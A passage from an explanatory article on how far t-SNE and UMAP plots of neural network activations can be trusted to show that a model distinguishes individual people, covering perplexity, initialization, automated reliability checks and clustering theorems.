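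Both sides accept that the plots don't preserve distances. Lause and colleagues also agree that nobody should trust the plots blindly or use their coordinates in further calculations, and they want researchers to check any finding in the original data. Oskolkov similarly considers the clusters "(mostly) not fake" and the distances between them "(mostly) fake".

Lause and colleagues endorse t-SNE and UMAP for forming hypotheses, including hypotheses about which groups are separate, but Chari and Pachter call this use counter-productive. How to interpret clean separation is also unresolved. In Lause and colleagues' own results, the silhouette score, a measure of how well groups are separated, was much higher in the plot than in the original gene data. They attribute this to the curse of dimensionality: in thousands of noisy dimensions, all distances start to look alike, so a plot that ignores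 those distances may be clearer. A sceptic could argue instead that the plot exaggerates the separation, which would be consistent with Bergam and colleagues' proof that barely separated data can produce a perfectly separated plot.

Lause and colleagues simulated cells whose types they knew in advance. Both t-SNE and UMAP separated the true types, while the elephant embedding and PCA did not. This supports their reading for data that contain real groups, but it can't show what the methods do when there are no groups, as in Irizarry's first example.

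### From cells to people

The geometric argument does not depend on genes, so it applies equally to neural network features. The distance between two people's clusters is unreliable evidence of how different the people are, yet Jeon and colleagues report, from a review of 136 papers, that researchers often interpret distances between clusters. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) also proves that preserving which points are neighbours can require many dimensions, even when the data are well clustered.

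The sizes of the measured losses don't carry over to other datasets, because they depend on the number of dimensions, the amount of noise, and the size of the groups relative to the number of neighbours. Chari and Pachter looked at 30 neighbours in datasets with thousands of cells. In the streaming example, each visit has only 29 others from the same customer. If the customers form clean clusters both in the activations and in the plot, the two sets of 30 neighbours must share at least 29 visits. The Jaccard distance would then be below 0.07, compared with more than 0.7 for the cells.

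Plots of people also differ from plots of cells in where their labels come from. Biologists often define cell types by clustering the same gene measurements that they later plot. Common software even passes one graph of neighbours to both the clustering program and the plotting program, so Chari and Pachter don't regard agreement between the two as independent confirmation. Plots of people have an advantage here because their labels come from a separate source, such as a customer's account or a record of who wrote each sample. The closest parallel in Chari and Pachter's paper is a set of mouse cells labelled by which of 96 drug combinations they had received, which the researchers read from a molecular barcode. There too, a cell's neighbours predicted its label less accurately in two dimensions than in more.

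Neural networks that process text give a better idea of how large this loss is. In *Learning representations of learning representations*, González-Márquez and Kobak (2024) used author-chosen keywords to sort just over half of about 24,000 abstracts submitted to a machine-learning conference into 45 topics. They then predicted each sorted abstract's topic from its nearest neighbours. With the activations of SBERT, a widely used text model, they were right 61.6% of the time before t-SNE and 56.8% after it. Across eight such models, t-SNE lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points. In *A Large Language Model–Powered Map of Metabolomics Research*, which plots another model's activations, t-SNE and UMAP were similarly accurate (56% and 54%), but t-SNE kept 33% of the original neighbours and UMAP only 14%.

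These results favour Lause and colleagues on the main point. Reducing a network's activations to two dimensions loses some information about labels but keeps most of it, at least for topics. Whether the same holds for people probably depends on how much of the variation in the activations comes from identity. That share is likely to be much smaller than the share that comes from topic in a text model.

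The reply doesn't address the mixing results, so they remain a problem. They matter most when the conclusion rests on a difference between two plots, such as colours that mix in the first layer and separate in the third. For each layer, a researcher can count how many of a visit's nearest neighbours in the 64-number activations belong to the same customer. If the count doesn't rise from the first layer to the third, the plots alone don't justify concluding that the third layer separates customers better.

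Researchers need to be especially careful when they add a customer's later visits to an old plot to test whether they land on the same island. UMAP allows this, but standard t-SNE does not. When Chari and Pachter added evenly spread random points to a UMAP plot of mouse brain cells, the points took on a structure like that of the cells. A new visit might therefore land on the customer's island only because UMAP tends to put points on the islands. The test would mean more if the researcher also added visits from strangers and they landed elsewhere.

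## The case for using the plot as a first look only

Many specialists take a middle position in the single-cell dispute. They think a t-SNE plot can reasonably suggest that a network tells people apart, but that a separate analysis has to test this.

### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

This position rests on a distinction associated with the statistician John Tukey. In exploratory analysis, researchers look through data for patterns they didn't predict. In confirmatory analysis, they state a hypothesis and how they will test it in advance, then check whether the data fit it. In *We need both exploratory and confirmatory* (1980), Tukey described exploration as an attitude that relies on display, and thought that finding the question often matters more than finding the answer. He wanted students to learn both kinds of analysis. In a passage quoted in *Data dredging is the Dionysian soul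 of science* (2018), he calls it "madness" to replace either with the other.

Planning matters because a researcher who tries many analyses will find patterns by chance. If a test wrongly reports a pattern 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests on data with no pattern is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A researcher who saves the activations of six layers and tries five perplexities on each has 30 plots to choose from. These plots all come from the same data, so the calculation doesn't apply exactly, but the best-looking one will still tend to overstate how well the network separates people.

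In exploratory use, the plot comes before the hypothesis and can change the direction of the research. Someone looking at the streaming plot might notice that one customer's visits form two separate clusters, guess that two people share the account, and check the times of the visits.

In papers on personalised systems, researchers often show first that their system predicts well, then add a t-SNE plot and describe it as confirming that the system has learned individual traits. By then they know what the plot ought to look like. They seldom say which pattern would have counted against their claim, and they can easily leave out a plot in which the colours mix. The plot adds little independent evidence if they would have published only a favourable one.

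### Guidance from de Bodt and colleagues

De Bodt and 20 co-authors give the most detailed advice in their 2025 review of low-dimensional embeddings, their term for flat layouts such as t-SNE plots. Their 20 recommendations cover four stages of the work:

- **Preparation:** Decide what the plot is for, and choose the method, the preprocessing and the measure of distance accordingly. Even changing one feature from metres to millimetres can alter the layout.
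- **Exploration:** Try several methods and settings, and colour the points by other recorded variables too. Investigate odd shapes, since an unusually long one can mean that somebody left the sample numbers in the data by mistake. Don't run further calculations on the two plot coordinates.
- **Presentation:** Give both axes the same scale, remove the tick marks, and consider drawing the points in random order so that one group doesn't hide another.
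- **Communication:** Report the software version and settings, including other settings tried, and say whether the plot prompted any later analysis. If the plot is important to the argument, report a measure of its quality, such as the share of nearest neighbours it preserves.

They also state the middle view directly: a flat embedding "should not be used to support definitive scientific statements about the data".

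The advice on colouring is especially useful for plots of people. The researcher with the streaming data can recolour the 600 points by device with almost no effort. If the islands match the devices as well as they match the people, device is a possible confound.

In one of the review's examples, a t-SNE plot of 3,450 human genotypes, some of the smallest clusters contained only a few people each, who turned out to be parents and siblings. But this kind of plot can also mislead, because a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two.

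De Bodt and colleagues also compared six methods on four datasets. Apart from PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, they tested multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to reproduce all the distances between points, and two methods that emphasise gradual change, Laplacian eigenmaps and PHATE. They measured local structure by the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that the plot kept, and global structure by the correlation between distances in the data and distances in the plot. These are the results for two of the datasets:

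| Method | Neighbours kept, mouse brain cells | Neighbours kept, Wikipedia text | Distance correlation, mouse brain cells | Distance correlation, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 2% | Below 1% | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| MDS | 4% | Below 1% | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Laplacian eigenmaps | 11% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| PHATE | 19% | 2% | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| t-SNE | 46% | 26% | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| UMAP | 25% | 8% | 0.53 | 0.23 |

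On all four datasets, t-SNE kept local structure best, and PCA and MDS kept global structure best, but the size of the advantage varied a lot. The Wikipedia dataset is the most similar to a network's activations, because a language model had turned each paragraph into 768 numbers. On that dataset, PCA preserved distances only slightly better than t-SNE and lost nearly all of each paragraph's nearest neighbours. The usual advice to switch to PCA when distances matter may therefore not help much with activations.

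The review warns that such scores are better for comparing methods than for judging a single plot. Nobody knows the best score possible in two dimensions for a given dataset, so it is hard to say whether 26% is good enough.

### Seven tasks, and the one that coloured plots usually serve

Whether a first look is useful also depends on what the researcher is looking for. Jeon and colleagues sorted the uses of flat plots into seven tasks and used earlier experiments and user studies to judge which methods suit each. Their tasks are listed here with examples from the streaming data.

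| Task | Example question | Better suited methods |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood identification | Which visits are most like this one? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Outlier identification | Which visits belong to no group? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Cluster identification | How many groups of visits are there? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Point distance investigation | How different are these two visits? | PCA, MDS |
| Class separability investigation | How distinct are the 20 customers? | PCA, MDS |
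| Cluster distance investigation | Is this group closer to that one or to a third? | PCA, MDS |
| Cluster density investigation | Which group's visits vary most? | PCA, MDS |

The first three tasks only require the plot to show which points are neighbours, while the other four require it to show how far apart things are.

Researchers usually use a plot coloured by person to judge class separability, which includes both how much the classes mix and how far apart they are. According to Jeon and colleagues, t-SNE shows the mixing fairly well but exaggerates the distance. In the streaming plot, colours that hardly mix would therefore be a reasonable hint that the activations separate the customers, but wide gaps would add very little evidence. Even the hint needs checking, because Chari and Pachter found cases where a plot misrepresented mixing.

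A researcher can use t-SNE for a task that suits it better, which is identifying clusters and then comparing them with the labels. They would hide the colours at first and draw a line around each cluster they see, and only then reveal the names and count how many clusters belong mainly to one customer. Hiding the colours also prevents the researcher from adjusting the settings until the colours separate.

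Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use methods such as t-SNE and UMAP in their research. Eight said they had tuned the settings by hand to get a plot that was attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated classes or clusters. Four had done so without understanding what the settings did. Three used UMAP partly because they feared that reviewers would object to a less familiar method.

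The same paper's literature review suggests that published work has similar problems. Jeon and colleagues found 312 papers in visualization journals and conferences and kept the 136 that met their criteria. Of these, 75 used t-SNE, 31 used UMAP, and 44% gave no reason for the choice of method. Researchers generally chose suitable methods for the three identification tasks, but did so much less often for the other four.

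In this review, "misuse" means only that a paper applied a method to a task it doesn't suit. The paper's conclusion may still be correct. By the same standard, about half the uses of PCA and MDS were misuses too. The researchers had to judge suitability mostly by the method's name, because almost none of the papers reported their settings.

All eight specialists interviewed agreed that misuse persists despite published warnings. Five partly blamed the software, since t-SNE and UMAP have polished, well-maintained libraries and the alternatives are harder to find and run. Two suspected that people prefer pictures with clearly separated clusters.

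### Confirmatory use in four sciences

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* examined how 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business used plots in their arguments. In some, the scientists used the plot to form hypotheses, which they then tested by other means. More often, they already had a grouping in mind and treated its appearance in the plot as confirmation, which the researchers call an "ad-hoc statistical test".

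For example, Pauliuc and colleagues (2020) tested whether an electronic tongue, a set of sensors for liquids, could be used to identify which flower a honey came from. They made a PCA plot of the measurements and took the separation between types of honey as confirmation.

Inferring from a plot that two groups are separate in the data is more defensible with PCA than with t-SNE. Because PCA is linear, groups that don't overlap in the plot can't overlap in the full data either, which t-SNE doesn't guarantee. The separation might still be an accident of a small sample, but it can't be an artifact of PCA.

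Even with PCA, a lack of separation proves little. Nurani and colleagues (2021) tried to distinguish three species of turmeric plant by their chemistry. PCA didn't separate the species clearly, but a method that uses the species labels to look for differences did. Trying that method next was sensible, but it can separate groups in a small sample even when no real difference exists, so the result needs to be checked on plants that weren't used to fit it.

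A third group of papers in the study combined the two uses. Cui and colleagues (2020) made a t-SNE plot of lung cells and first checked that it separated diseased from normal tissue. They then recoloured the same plot by the levels of two proteins to look for something new. The first step tested the plot, because they already had good reason to think the tissues differed. A researcher could run the same test with the streaming data after a probe had shown that the activations identify the customers. If the plot then failed to separate the customers, the researcher would know that it had missed information in the activations.

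The study excluded computer science, and most of the plots it examined used PCA, so it doesn't show how often machine-learning researchers use t-SNE as confirmation. Its main recommendation still applies to them, which is to train a classifier on all the dimensions to find out whether data contain enough information to separate known groups. Any two-dimensional plot discards some of that information. The study also criticises running significance tests on a plot's coordinates. With t-SNE, such a test would partly measure gaps that the method had widened.

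### Is the middle view too strict or too permissive?

The case that limiting the plot to a first look is too strict rests first on doubts about the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. In *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing*, Gelman (2025) argues that both compare the data with what some model would lead us to expect. A pattern in a graph is surprising only relative to an expectation, and people doing exploratory work often leave that expectation unstated. He advises making it as explicit as possible.

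Shuffling the customers' names supplies such an expectation for a t-SNE plot. *Exploratory and confirmatory data analysis* (2022), an earlier post by Gelman, quotes Rubin and Donkin's definition of confirmatory tests as planned tests of hypotheses set in advance. The shuffling test meets that definition if the researcher chooses the layer, the perplexity and the measure of agreement beforehand, so a rule that plots can never test anything is too strict.

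However, the test rules out very little, since a confound such as the customer's device could produce the same result. Careful planning protects against chance and selective reporting, but the test can still only show some connection with the names, not whether the network has learned features specific to individuals.

The objection that this view is too permissive is stronger. Chari and Pachter objected to exploratory use on the grounds that nobody knows in advance what a plot will preserve. The most serious consequence is that a first look can end an investigation too early. A false positive leads to a test that can expose it, but if the colours mix because identity occupies only a few of the 64 numbers, a researcher who relies on the plot to decide what to test may never train the probe that would have found it.

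Researchers who colour the points by person already have the hypothesis and the labels, and a probe usually takes little compute to train, so they can train one whatever the plot looks like. The plot is then nearly unnecessary for testing whether the activations distinguish people. It is much more useful for raising questions that nobody had thought to ask, such as why one customer's points form two clusters or why two customers share one.

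Readers may also treat a published plot as proof even if it is labelled exploratory. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern of misuse when they excluded papers from before 2016, the year *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* appeared, so published advice seems to have had limited effect. Irizarry would keep such plots out of papers' results, while de Bodt and colleagues would publish them with their settings and limitations. The second policy is reasonable if the paper also reports how often a visit's nearest neighbours in the activations belong to the same customer. Readers could then see whether the plot exaggerates the separation.

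## How perplexity, starting layout and choice of data change the picture

The same activations can produce very different t-SNE plots depending on the perplexity, the starting layout, how long the algorithm runs and which people the researcher includes. Each choice can create or remove the clusters that a reader takes as evidence.

### Perplexity in data with known structure

The best-known experiments on this are in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*. The researchers built small artificial datasets, so they knew what a faithful plot should look like, and plotted most of them at several perplexities between 2 and 100. They normally ran the algorithm for 5,000 rounds and set the learning rate, which scales the size of each move, to 10.

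One dataset had no structure, only 500 random points from a single bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions. The plot seemed to show clear clusters at perplexity 2, but at perplexity 30 the points spread out evenly. The even spread is accurate, because random points in so many dimensions are all roughly the same distance apart. The false clusters appear because a perplexity of 2 gives nearly all of a point's neighbour probability to its two or so nearest neighbours, which links the points into many small groups. Almost nothing pulls these groups towards each other, so repulsion pushes them apart.

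If a network had learned nothing about the streaming customers, clumps like these would usually mix colours, and a reader could recognise them as noise. Clumps are more likely to mislead in the handwriting study, because a moment's two nearest neighbours may be the moments just before and after it. At a low perplexity, every clump could then have a single colour even if the activations contained no lasting information about the writer.

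In another dataset, one cluster was ten times as spread out as the other, but t-SNE drew them at about the same size. This happens because the algorithm finds a separate width for each point, which cancels out differences in density. A customer whose visits are all nearly identical can therefore get as large a cluster as a customer who watches something different every night.

Distances between clusters also depend on perplexity. The researchers placed three clusters of 50 points in a row, with one gap five times as wide as the other. At perplexity 50, the plot showed the difference between the gaps. At lower perplexities, the clusters looked equally far apart, and at 100, one of them looked much too small. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result.

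The number of points in a cluster explains most of this. A point in a cluster of 50 has only 49 others with it, which can supply a perplexity of at most 49. To reach 50, the algorithm has to give some probability to points in other clusters, and the nearer cluster gets most of it. The resulting attraction reflects the real distances between clusters. With 200 points per cluster, the algorithm can reach a perplexity of 100 using only points in the same cluster, so the layout contains almost no information about which clusters are close.

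The documentation of smallvis, an R package for experimenting with t-SNE and similar methods, reports a repeat of the experiment that supports this explanation. With 200 points per cluster, the plot is good once the perplexity is also 200. The documentation doesn't fully explain why one cluster shrinks at higher perplexities. Replacing the Student-t curve with a Gaussian didn't solve the problem. A variant that also gave each point its own width on the page solved it, but relied on the data already being effectively two-dimensional.

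Stopping too early causes a different error. With two well-separated clusters at perplexity 30, the researchers stopped the algorithm after 10, 20, 60 and 120 rounds and saw clusters squeezed into lines or single points. Suppose each cluster has 50 points. All 100 start close together, so similarity in the plot is spread almost evenly over 9,900 ordered pairs. In the data, nearly all the similarity belongs to the 4,900 pairs within clusters. Points in the same cluster therefore attract each other on average, and each cluster collapses. Once the clusters have moved apart, similarity in the plot is also concentrated on those 4,900 pairs. Points in the same cluster that aren't close neighbours then begin to repel each other, and the cluster spreads out. A plot from an unfinished run can therefore make people look more sharply separated than a plot from a finished run would.

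### Thirty visits per person

In the streaming example, each visit has 29 others by the same customer and 570 by other customers. The table shows the smallest share of a visit's neighbour probability that must go to other customers' visits. This is calculated from the entropy formula, assuming the share is spread evenly over all 570.

| Perplexity | Smallest share for other customers | Likely effect on the plot |
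|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | One customer's visits may split into several clumps |
| 30 | 0.35% | Roughly one island per customer, if the activations are clustered that way |
| 100 | 23% | Similar customers move closer together and may merge |

If the outside share goes only to the three most similar customers, it has to be nearly half at perplexity 100. The plot would then reflect more about which customers resemble each other and less about whether each one is distinct. The outside share begins at a perplexity of almost exactly 30, the common default.

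Real customers don't all make 30 visits. If one of the 20 made only six, each of those visits would have at least 26% of its neighbour probability on other people's visits at perplexity 30, so that customer's island could easily merge with someone else's. For a customer with 300 visits, the same perplexity covers about a tenth of them, and they might split into several islands. Perplexity is a single number for the whole plot, so no value suits both customers. Plotting the same number of visits for everyone avoids the problem, but it discards data.

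General rules for choosing perplexity don't account for group size. One common suggestion is 1% to 10% of the number of points, which would be 6 to 60 in the streaming plot. *Towards a comprehensive visualization of structure in data* (2021) argues that t-SNE can show large-scale structure if the perplexity is high enough. In one of its examples, the complete structure began to appear only when the perplexity exceeded 30% of the number of points. In the streaming plot, that would be 180, six times the number of visits per customer.

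Some researchers choose the perplexity that separates the groups best, which biases the plot toward showing distinct groups. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025), which compares collections of safety tests for language models, describes "optimizing for maximum differences". The researchers compared perplexities of 30 and 50, partly by silhouette score. The bias is probably small because they had only two candidates.

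### Starting layout and other settings

In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021), Kobak and Linderman tested how much the starting layout matters. In one test, they used 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. With random starting positions, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangled web with several tears. When t-SNE started from a PCA layout and UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps, both produced a circle.

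The knot is a local minimum. Each small move mainly pulls close neighbours together, but untying the knot would require moving whole sections past one another. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) explains the same effect mathematically for UMAP. UMAP's usual starting layout is already close to the best solution to a simplified version of the problem, and the later moves mostly refine local detail.

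Kobak and Linderman then used three datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells to reassess an earlier claim that UMAP preserves large-scale structure better than t-SNE. They measured the correlation between distances in the data and in the plot. They also plotted random subsamples and measured how well the positions agreed with those in the full plot.

| Method and starting layout | Correlation of distances | Agreement with subsamples |
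|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.18 to 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.33 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.28 to 0.66 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| UMAP, random | 0.14 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.98 |

The starting layout mattered much more than the choice of method. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* notes that most t-SNE programs now start from PCA, so the starting layout is mainly a problem for older plots and software that still starts from random positions.

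When groups are well separated, changing the random seed usually moves the islands without creating or removing any. But a poor starting layout can split a group. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, UMAP with a random start put one type of immune cell on both sides of a large central cluster, although the two parts shared many neighbours in the data. If one streaming customer appeared as two distant islands, a researcher should rule out a poor starting layout before looking for a second person on the account.

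Starting from PCA makes the plot easy to reproduce, but it can also hide uncertainty. Every run starts from the same layout and ends with nearly the same one, so ten matching plots provide little more evidence than one. Using several random starts, or leaving out some of the visits each time, would be a better test.

The learning rate matters mostly for large datasets. Many programs have used a default of 200, which works for a few thousand points. With hundreds of thousands of points, the layout may be unfinished when the algorithm stops, and one continuous cluster can appear as several pieces. A common remedy is to set the rate to the number of points divided by 12 whenever that exceeds 200. The 600 streaming visits can keep the default, but all 1.5 million time steps of the handwriting data would need a rate of 125,000.

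Exaggeration strengthens the attractions between points. Programs normally use it only in the early rounds. If a researcher keeps it on throughout, the islands shrink and the white space grows, and Kobak and Linderman note that the result looks very similar to a UMAP plot. The width of the gaps therefore depends partly on how the researcher chooses to draw the plot.

Running PCA before t-SNE speeds up the calculation and can remove noise that obscures which points are neighbours. But if the network encodes identity in a few units that vary only slightly, PCA could remove that information before t-SNE runs.

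### Automated checks

Several tools are meant to replace judging plots by eye. They don't need the customers' names, so a researcher can use them to choose a perplexity without looking at the colours.

Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, compare each point's surroundings before and after plotting. Their tool, scDEED, works as follows:

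1. It shuffles each measured feature separately across the points, which destroys any real similarity between them.
2. It reduces both the real and the shuffled data with PCA, if the user wants this.
3. It makes a plot of each.
4. For each point, it finds the nearest half of the other points in the data and the nearest half in the plot. It lists the plot distances to each set, ordered from nearest to farthest neighbour, and calculates the correlation between the two lists.
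5. It does the same for the shuffled data, which shows what scores arise by chance.
6. It labels a point dubious if its score is no higher than the lowest 5% of chance scores, and trustworthy if it is at least as high as the top 5%.

The tool then recommends the perplexity with the fewest dubious points. Xia and colleagues tried it on 24,985 cells from *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal. At the original study's perplexity of 40, it labelled 4.77% of the cells dubious. One type of neuron formed two clusters, even though the gene activity in the two was hardly distinguishable. At the recommended perplexity of 230, the clusters merged and the share of dubious cells fell to 0.51%.

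The default settings would suit the streaming data less well. The default neighbourhood is half the dataset, or 300 visits, so the score would mostly reflect how the customers are arranged relative to each other. Setting the neighbourhood to 5%, or 30 visits, would focus the score on individual customers, but on the *Hydra* data that setting labelled almost every cell trustworthy. If the user applies PCA first, scDEED compares the plot with the reduced data, so it can't detect anything PCA removed.

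Two older tools are EMBEDR, which checks whether t-SNE's error for each point is lower than chance would produce, and DynamicViz, which resamples and replots the data to measure how much the distances between a point and its neighbours vary. Xia and colleagues object that EMBEDR tends to choose the highest perplexity available, because t-SNE's error usually falls as perplexity rises. They also point out that DynamicViz measures only stability and doesn't compare the plot with distances in the original data.

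Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, look for points that would move a long way if the data changed slightly. They change one point's data and calculate its new best position while keeping the other points in the finished plot fixed. The perturbation score is how far the point moves after a moderate change, and the singularity score is how sensitive it is to an infinitesimal one. High singularity scores scattered across a plot suggest that the perplexity is too low. They recommend raising the perplexity until the highest scores stop falling quickly.

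They also tested the perturbation score on the activations of a neural network that classifies images. They gave it the kinds of pictures it was trained to recognise, along with pictures of textures, which it was not trained to recognise. In the t-SNE plot, some textures landed inside neat clusters of deer, trucks and cars. The perturbation score picked out these misplaced points with an average accuracy of 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A t-SNE plot of customers' visits could likewise place a stranger's visit inside one customer's cluster.

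Zabel, Hennig and Nieselt (2026), in *Visualizing stability*, let all the points move together. In a finished layout, the slope of the cost $C$ is zero. If the activations $x$ change slightly, the positions $y$ must shift so that the slope stays at zero, which gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial y^2}\right)^{+} \frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial x\,\partial y}$$

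The plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse because sliding or rotating the whole plot leaves the loss unchanged. For the streaming data, the result would show which of the 64 units most influence a customer's position. If the researcher also knows how noisy the activations are, the result shows how uncertain each position is. It applies only to one finished plot, not to plots made with other seeds or perplexities.

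*MEDAL* (Chang, Zikry and Allen, 2026), the newest of these tools, compares perplexities by testing on held-out data, as is standard in supervised learning. For each perplexity, it makes a t-SNE plot from the rest of the data and trains a neural network with two halves. The first half learns to reproduce each point's position in the plot, and the second learns to reconstruct the original measurements from that position. The method then selects the perplexity with the smallest reconstruction error on the held-out data. A very low perplexity gives a large error because it splits the training data into fragments that don't suit new points.

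The checks can disagree widely about which perplexity is best:

| Check | *Hydra* cells | Mouse stem cells | Mouse brain cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| scDEED | 230 | 3 | 10 or 145 |
| EMBEDR | 410 | Failed | 145 |
| DynamicViz | Not reported | 20 | 10 |
| Singularity score | Not reported | 25 | 95 |
| MEDAL | 499 | Not reported | Not reported |

The *Hydra* results come from two studies that considered different candidate values, which may explain part of their disagreement. The two values for scDEED on brain cells come from two ways of using its scores. Still, there is no agreed answer, and a check that suits cells may not suit people. MEDAL, for example, favours plots that preserve whatever varies most. If the activations mostly reflect which film someone chose, the plot with the lowest error might mix up the customers. Chang and colleagues also caution that their method will copy any false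 structure in the plot it learns from.

### Choosing which people to plot

A plot also depends on whom the researcher includes. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2017) are unusually open about this choice in *Telepath*, which describes a recommender system at the online retailer JD.com that predicts shoppers' clicks from product images. They selected three groups of about 6,000 users each: those who had last viewed cookies, beach shoes or a mobile phone. They then calculated each user's activations from the other items that user had recently viewed.

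A t-SNE plot of all three groups showed no clear clusters, but the separation was better with only two groups. Wang and colleagues compare this to people finding it easier to decide when they have fewer choices. A simpler explanation is that removing a group removes its overlap with the other two. It also makes same-group neighbours more likely by chance, since a point's nearest neighbour would belong to its own group a third of the time with three equal groups and half the time with two.

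If the researchers had published only the two-group plots, readers would have thought much better of the network. Those plots show shared interests, with one dot per shopper, but the same selection effect applies to plots of individuals. A researcher with 20 streaming customers can choose ten of them in 184,756 ways, and some choices will produce much cleaner plots than others. Picking the most active customers can have a similar effect, because people with long histories may be easier to tell apart. *PERSCEN* sampled its ten users at random, which is better, but several random samples would be better still.

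The choice of colours also matters. Chang and colleagues show a t-SNE plot of retinal cells from several macaques that looks coherent when coloured by cell type but shows strong differences between individuals when coloured by animal. A paper that printed only one version would leave out part of what the layout contains.

### When the picture stays the same

Agreement across settings helps rule out some explanations. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* shows five runs on a knotted loop at perplexity 2, of which two produced a circle and three produced different shapes with false breaks. Five runs at perplexity 50 looked identical apart from rotation or reflection. If the 20 streaming islands persist at perplexities from 10 to 60, from several random starts, and with a fifth of the visits left out, they are unlikely to be the result of an unlucky seed or a badly chosen perplexity.

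t-SNE can still make the same error in every run, such as evening out the sizes of clusters, and Bergam and colleagues describe failures that no choice of perplexity can fix. Stability also doesn't show why the activations are grouped as they are, since a confound such as the customer's device could produce the same 20 islands every time. An unstable plot doesn't mean that the network has failed to learn about individuals, because a probe might still identify them reliably.

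## Whether clusters in the plot mean clusters in the activations

If the activations contain well-separated clusters, t-SNE usually shows them, and mathematicians have proved that it must under certain conditions. But someone reading a plot needs the reverse inference, from clusters in the plot to clusters in the activations. No theorem supports that inference in general, and researchers have recently proved that the clusters in a plot are almost no guide to how strong the clusters in the activations are.

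### What the guarantees cover

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed early exaggeration, the opening rounds in which the algorithm multiplies all the attractions. Write $\alpha$ for the exaggeration factor, $h$ for the learning rate, $n$ for the number of points and $m$ for the number in a given cluster. Their theorem has three conditions:

- Any two points in the same cluster have a similarity $p_{ij}$ of at least $1/(10nm)$.
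- For a point in the cluster, $\alpha h$ times the sum of its similarities to the rest of the cluster lies between 1/100 and 9/10.
- All points start inside a small square, 0.02 units wide.

The cluster then shrinks exponentially in the plot, down to a size that depends on how similar its points are to points in other clusters.

The streaming example easily meets the first condition. If each visit spreads its neighbour probability evenly over the same customer's other 29 visits, each similarity is about 1/17,400, above the theorem's minimum of 1/180,000. But the common settings $\alpha = 12$ and $h = 200$ violate the second condition, because with 600 visits the product is about 4.

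Shrinking alone doesn't make clusters visible, since two of them could shrink onto the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger thought this extremely unlikely but didn't rule it out. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, did so for clusters that are "spherical" and "well-separated". Both terms depend on a number $\gamma$ and on a typical squared distance $b$ for each cluster:

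- **Spherical:** No two points in the cluster have a squared distance below $b/(1+\gamma)$, and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of $b$.
- **Well-separated:** Two points from different clusters have a squared distance of at least $(1 + \gamma \log n)$ times the larger of the two clusters' $b$.

For such data, with at least 99% probability over the random start, any two points in the same cluster end up at most half as far apart in the plot as either is from any point outside the cluster. The proof tracks the centres of the clusters, which start at slightly different random positions and barely move while the clusters shrink around them. In this setting, the distances between clusters in the plot therefore come from the random start, not the data.

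The theorem is hard to apply to ordinary t-SNE plots. It requires the number of clusters to be far below the fifth root of the number of points, so 20 customers would need far more than 3.2 million visits. It also describes the layout at the end of early exaggeration, before the rounds that produce the final plot. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) found experimentally that the layout changes significantly during those later rounds.

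Real data often fail the conditions too. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) tested several datasets in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, and none met both of Arora and colleagues' conditions. In one of them, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers often use to demonstrate t-SNE, 48% of the pairs within clusters violated Linderman and Steinerberger's first condition. The theorems help to explain why t-SNE can find clusters, but they can seldom be used to verify a particular plot.

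They also all assume that the data contain clusters. For "clustered data", Linderman and Steinerberger remark that if a plot made with a large exaggeration factor shows $k$ clusters, the data contain exactly $k$. This could help a researcher count clusters that exist, but it can't help establish that they exist.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Bergam and colleagues asked what a clustered plot implies about the data. Their main results follow from one property of t-SNE, which Lee and Verleysen had pointed out in 2011. Adding the same constant to every squared distance does not change the method's input probabilities.

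To see why, write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between activations $i$ and $j$, and add $C$ to every squared distance between different points. The probability that $i$ picks $j$ as its neighbour becomes

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\, e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2} \sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$$

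The factor containing $C$ appears in every term, so it cancels. This holds at any width $\sigma_i$, so the width that gives the chosen perplexity is also unchanged. After this step, t-SNE uses only the probabilities, so the two datasets have the same possible layouts.

Points with the new distances always exist. If each point moves $\sqrt{C/2}$ along an extra dimension of its own, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between any two points grows by $C/2 + C/2 = C$.

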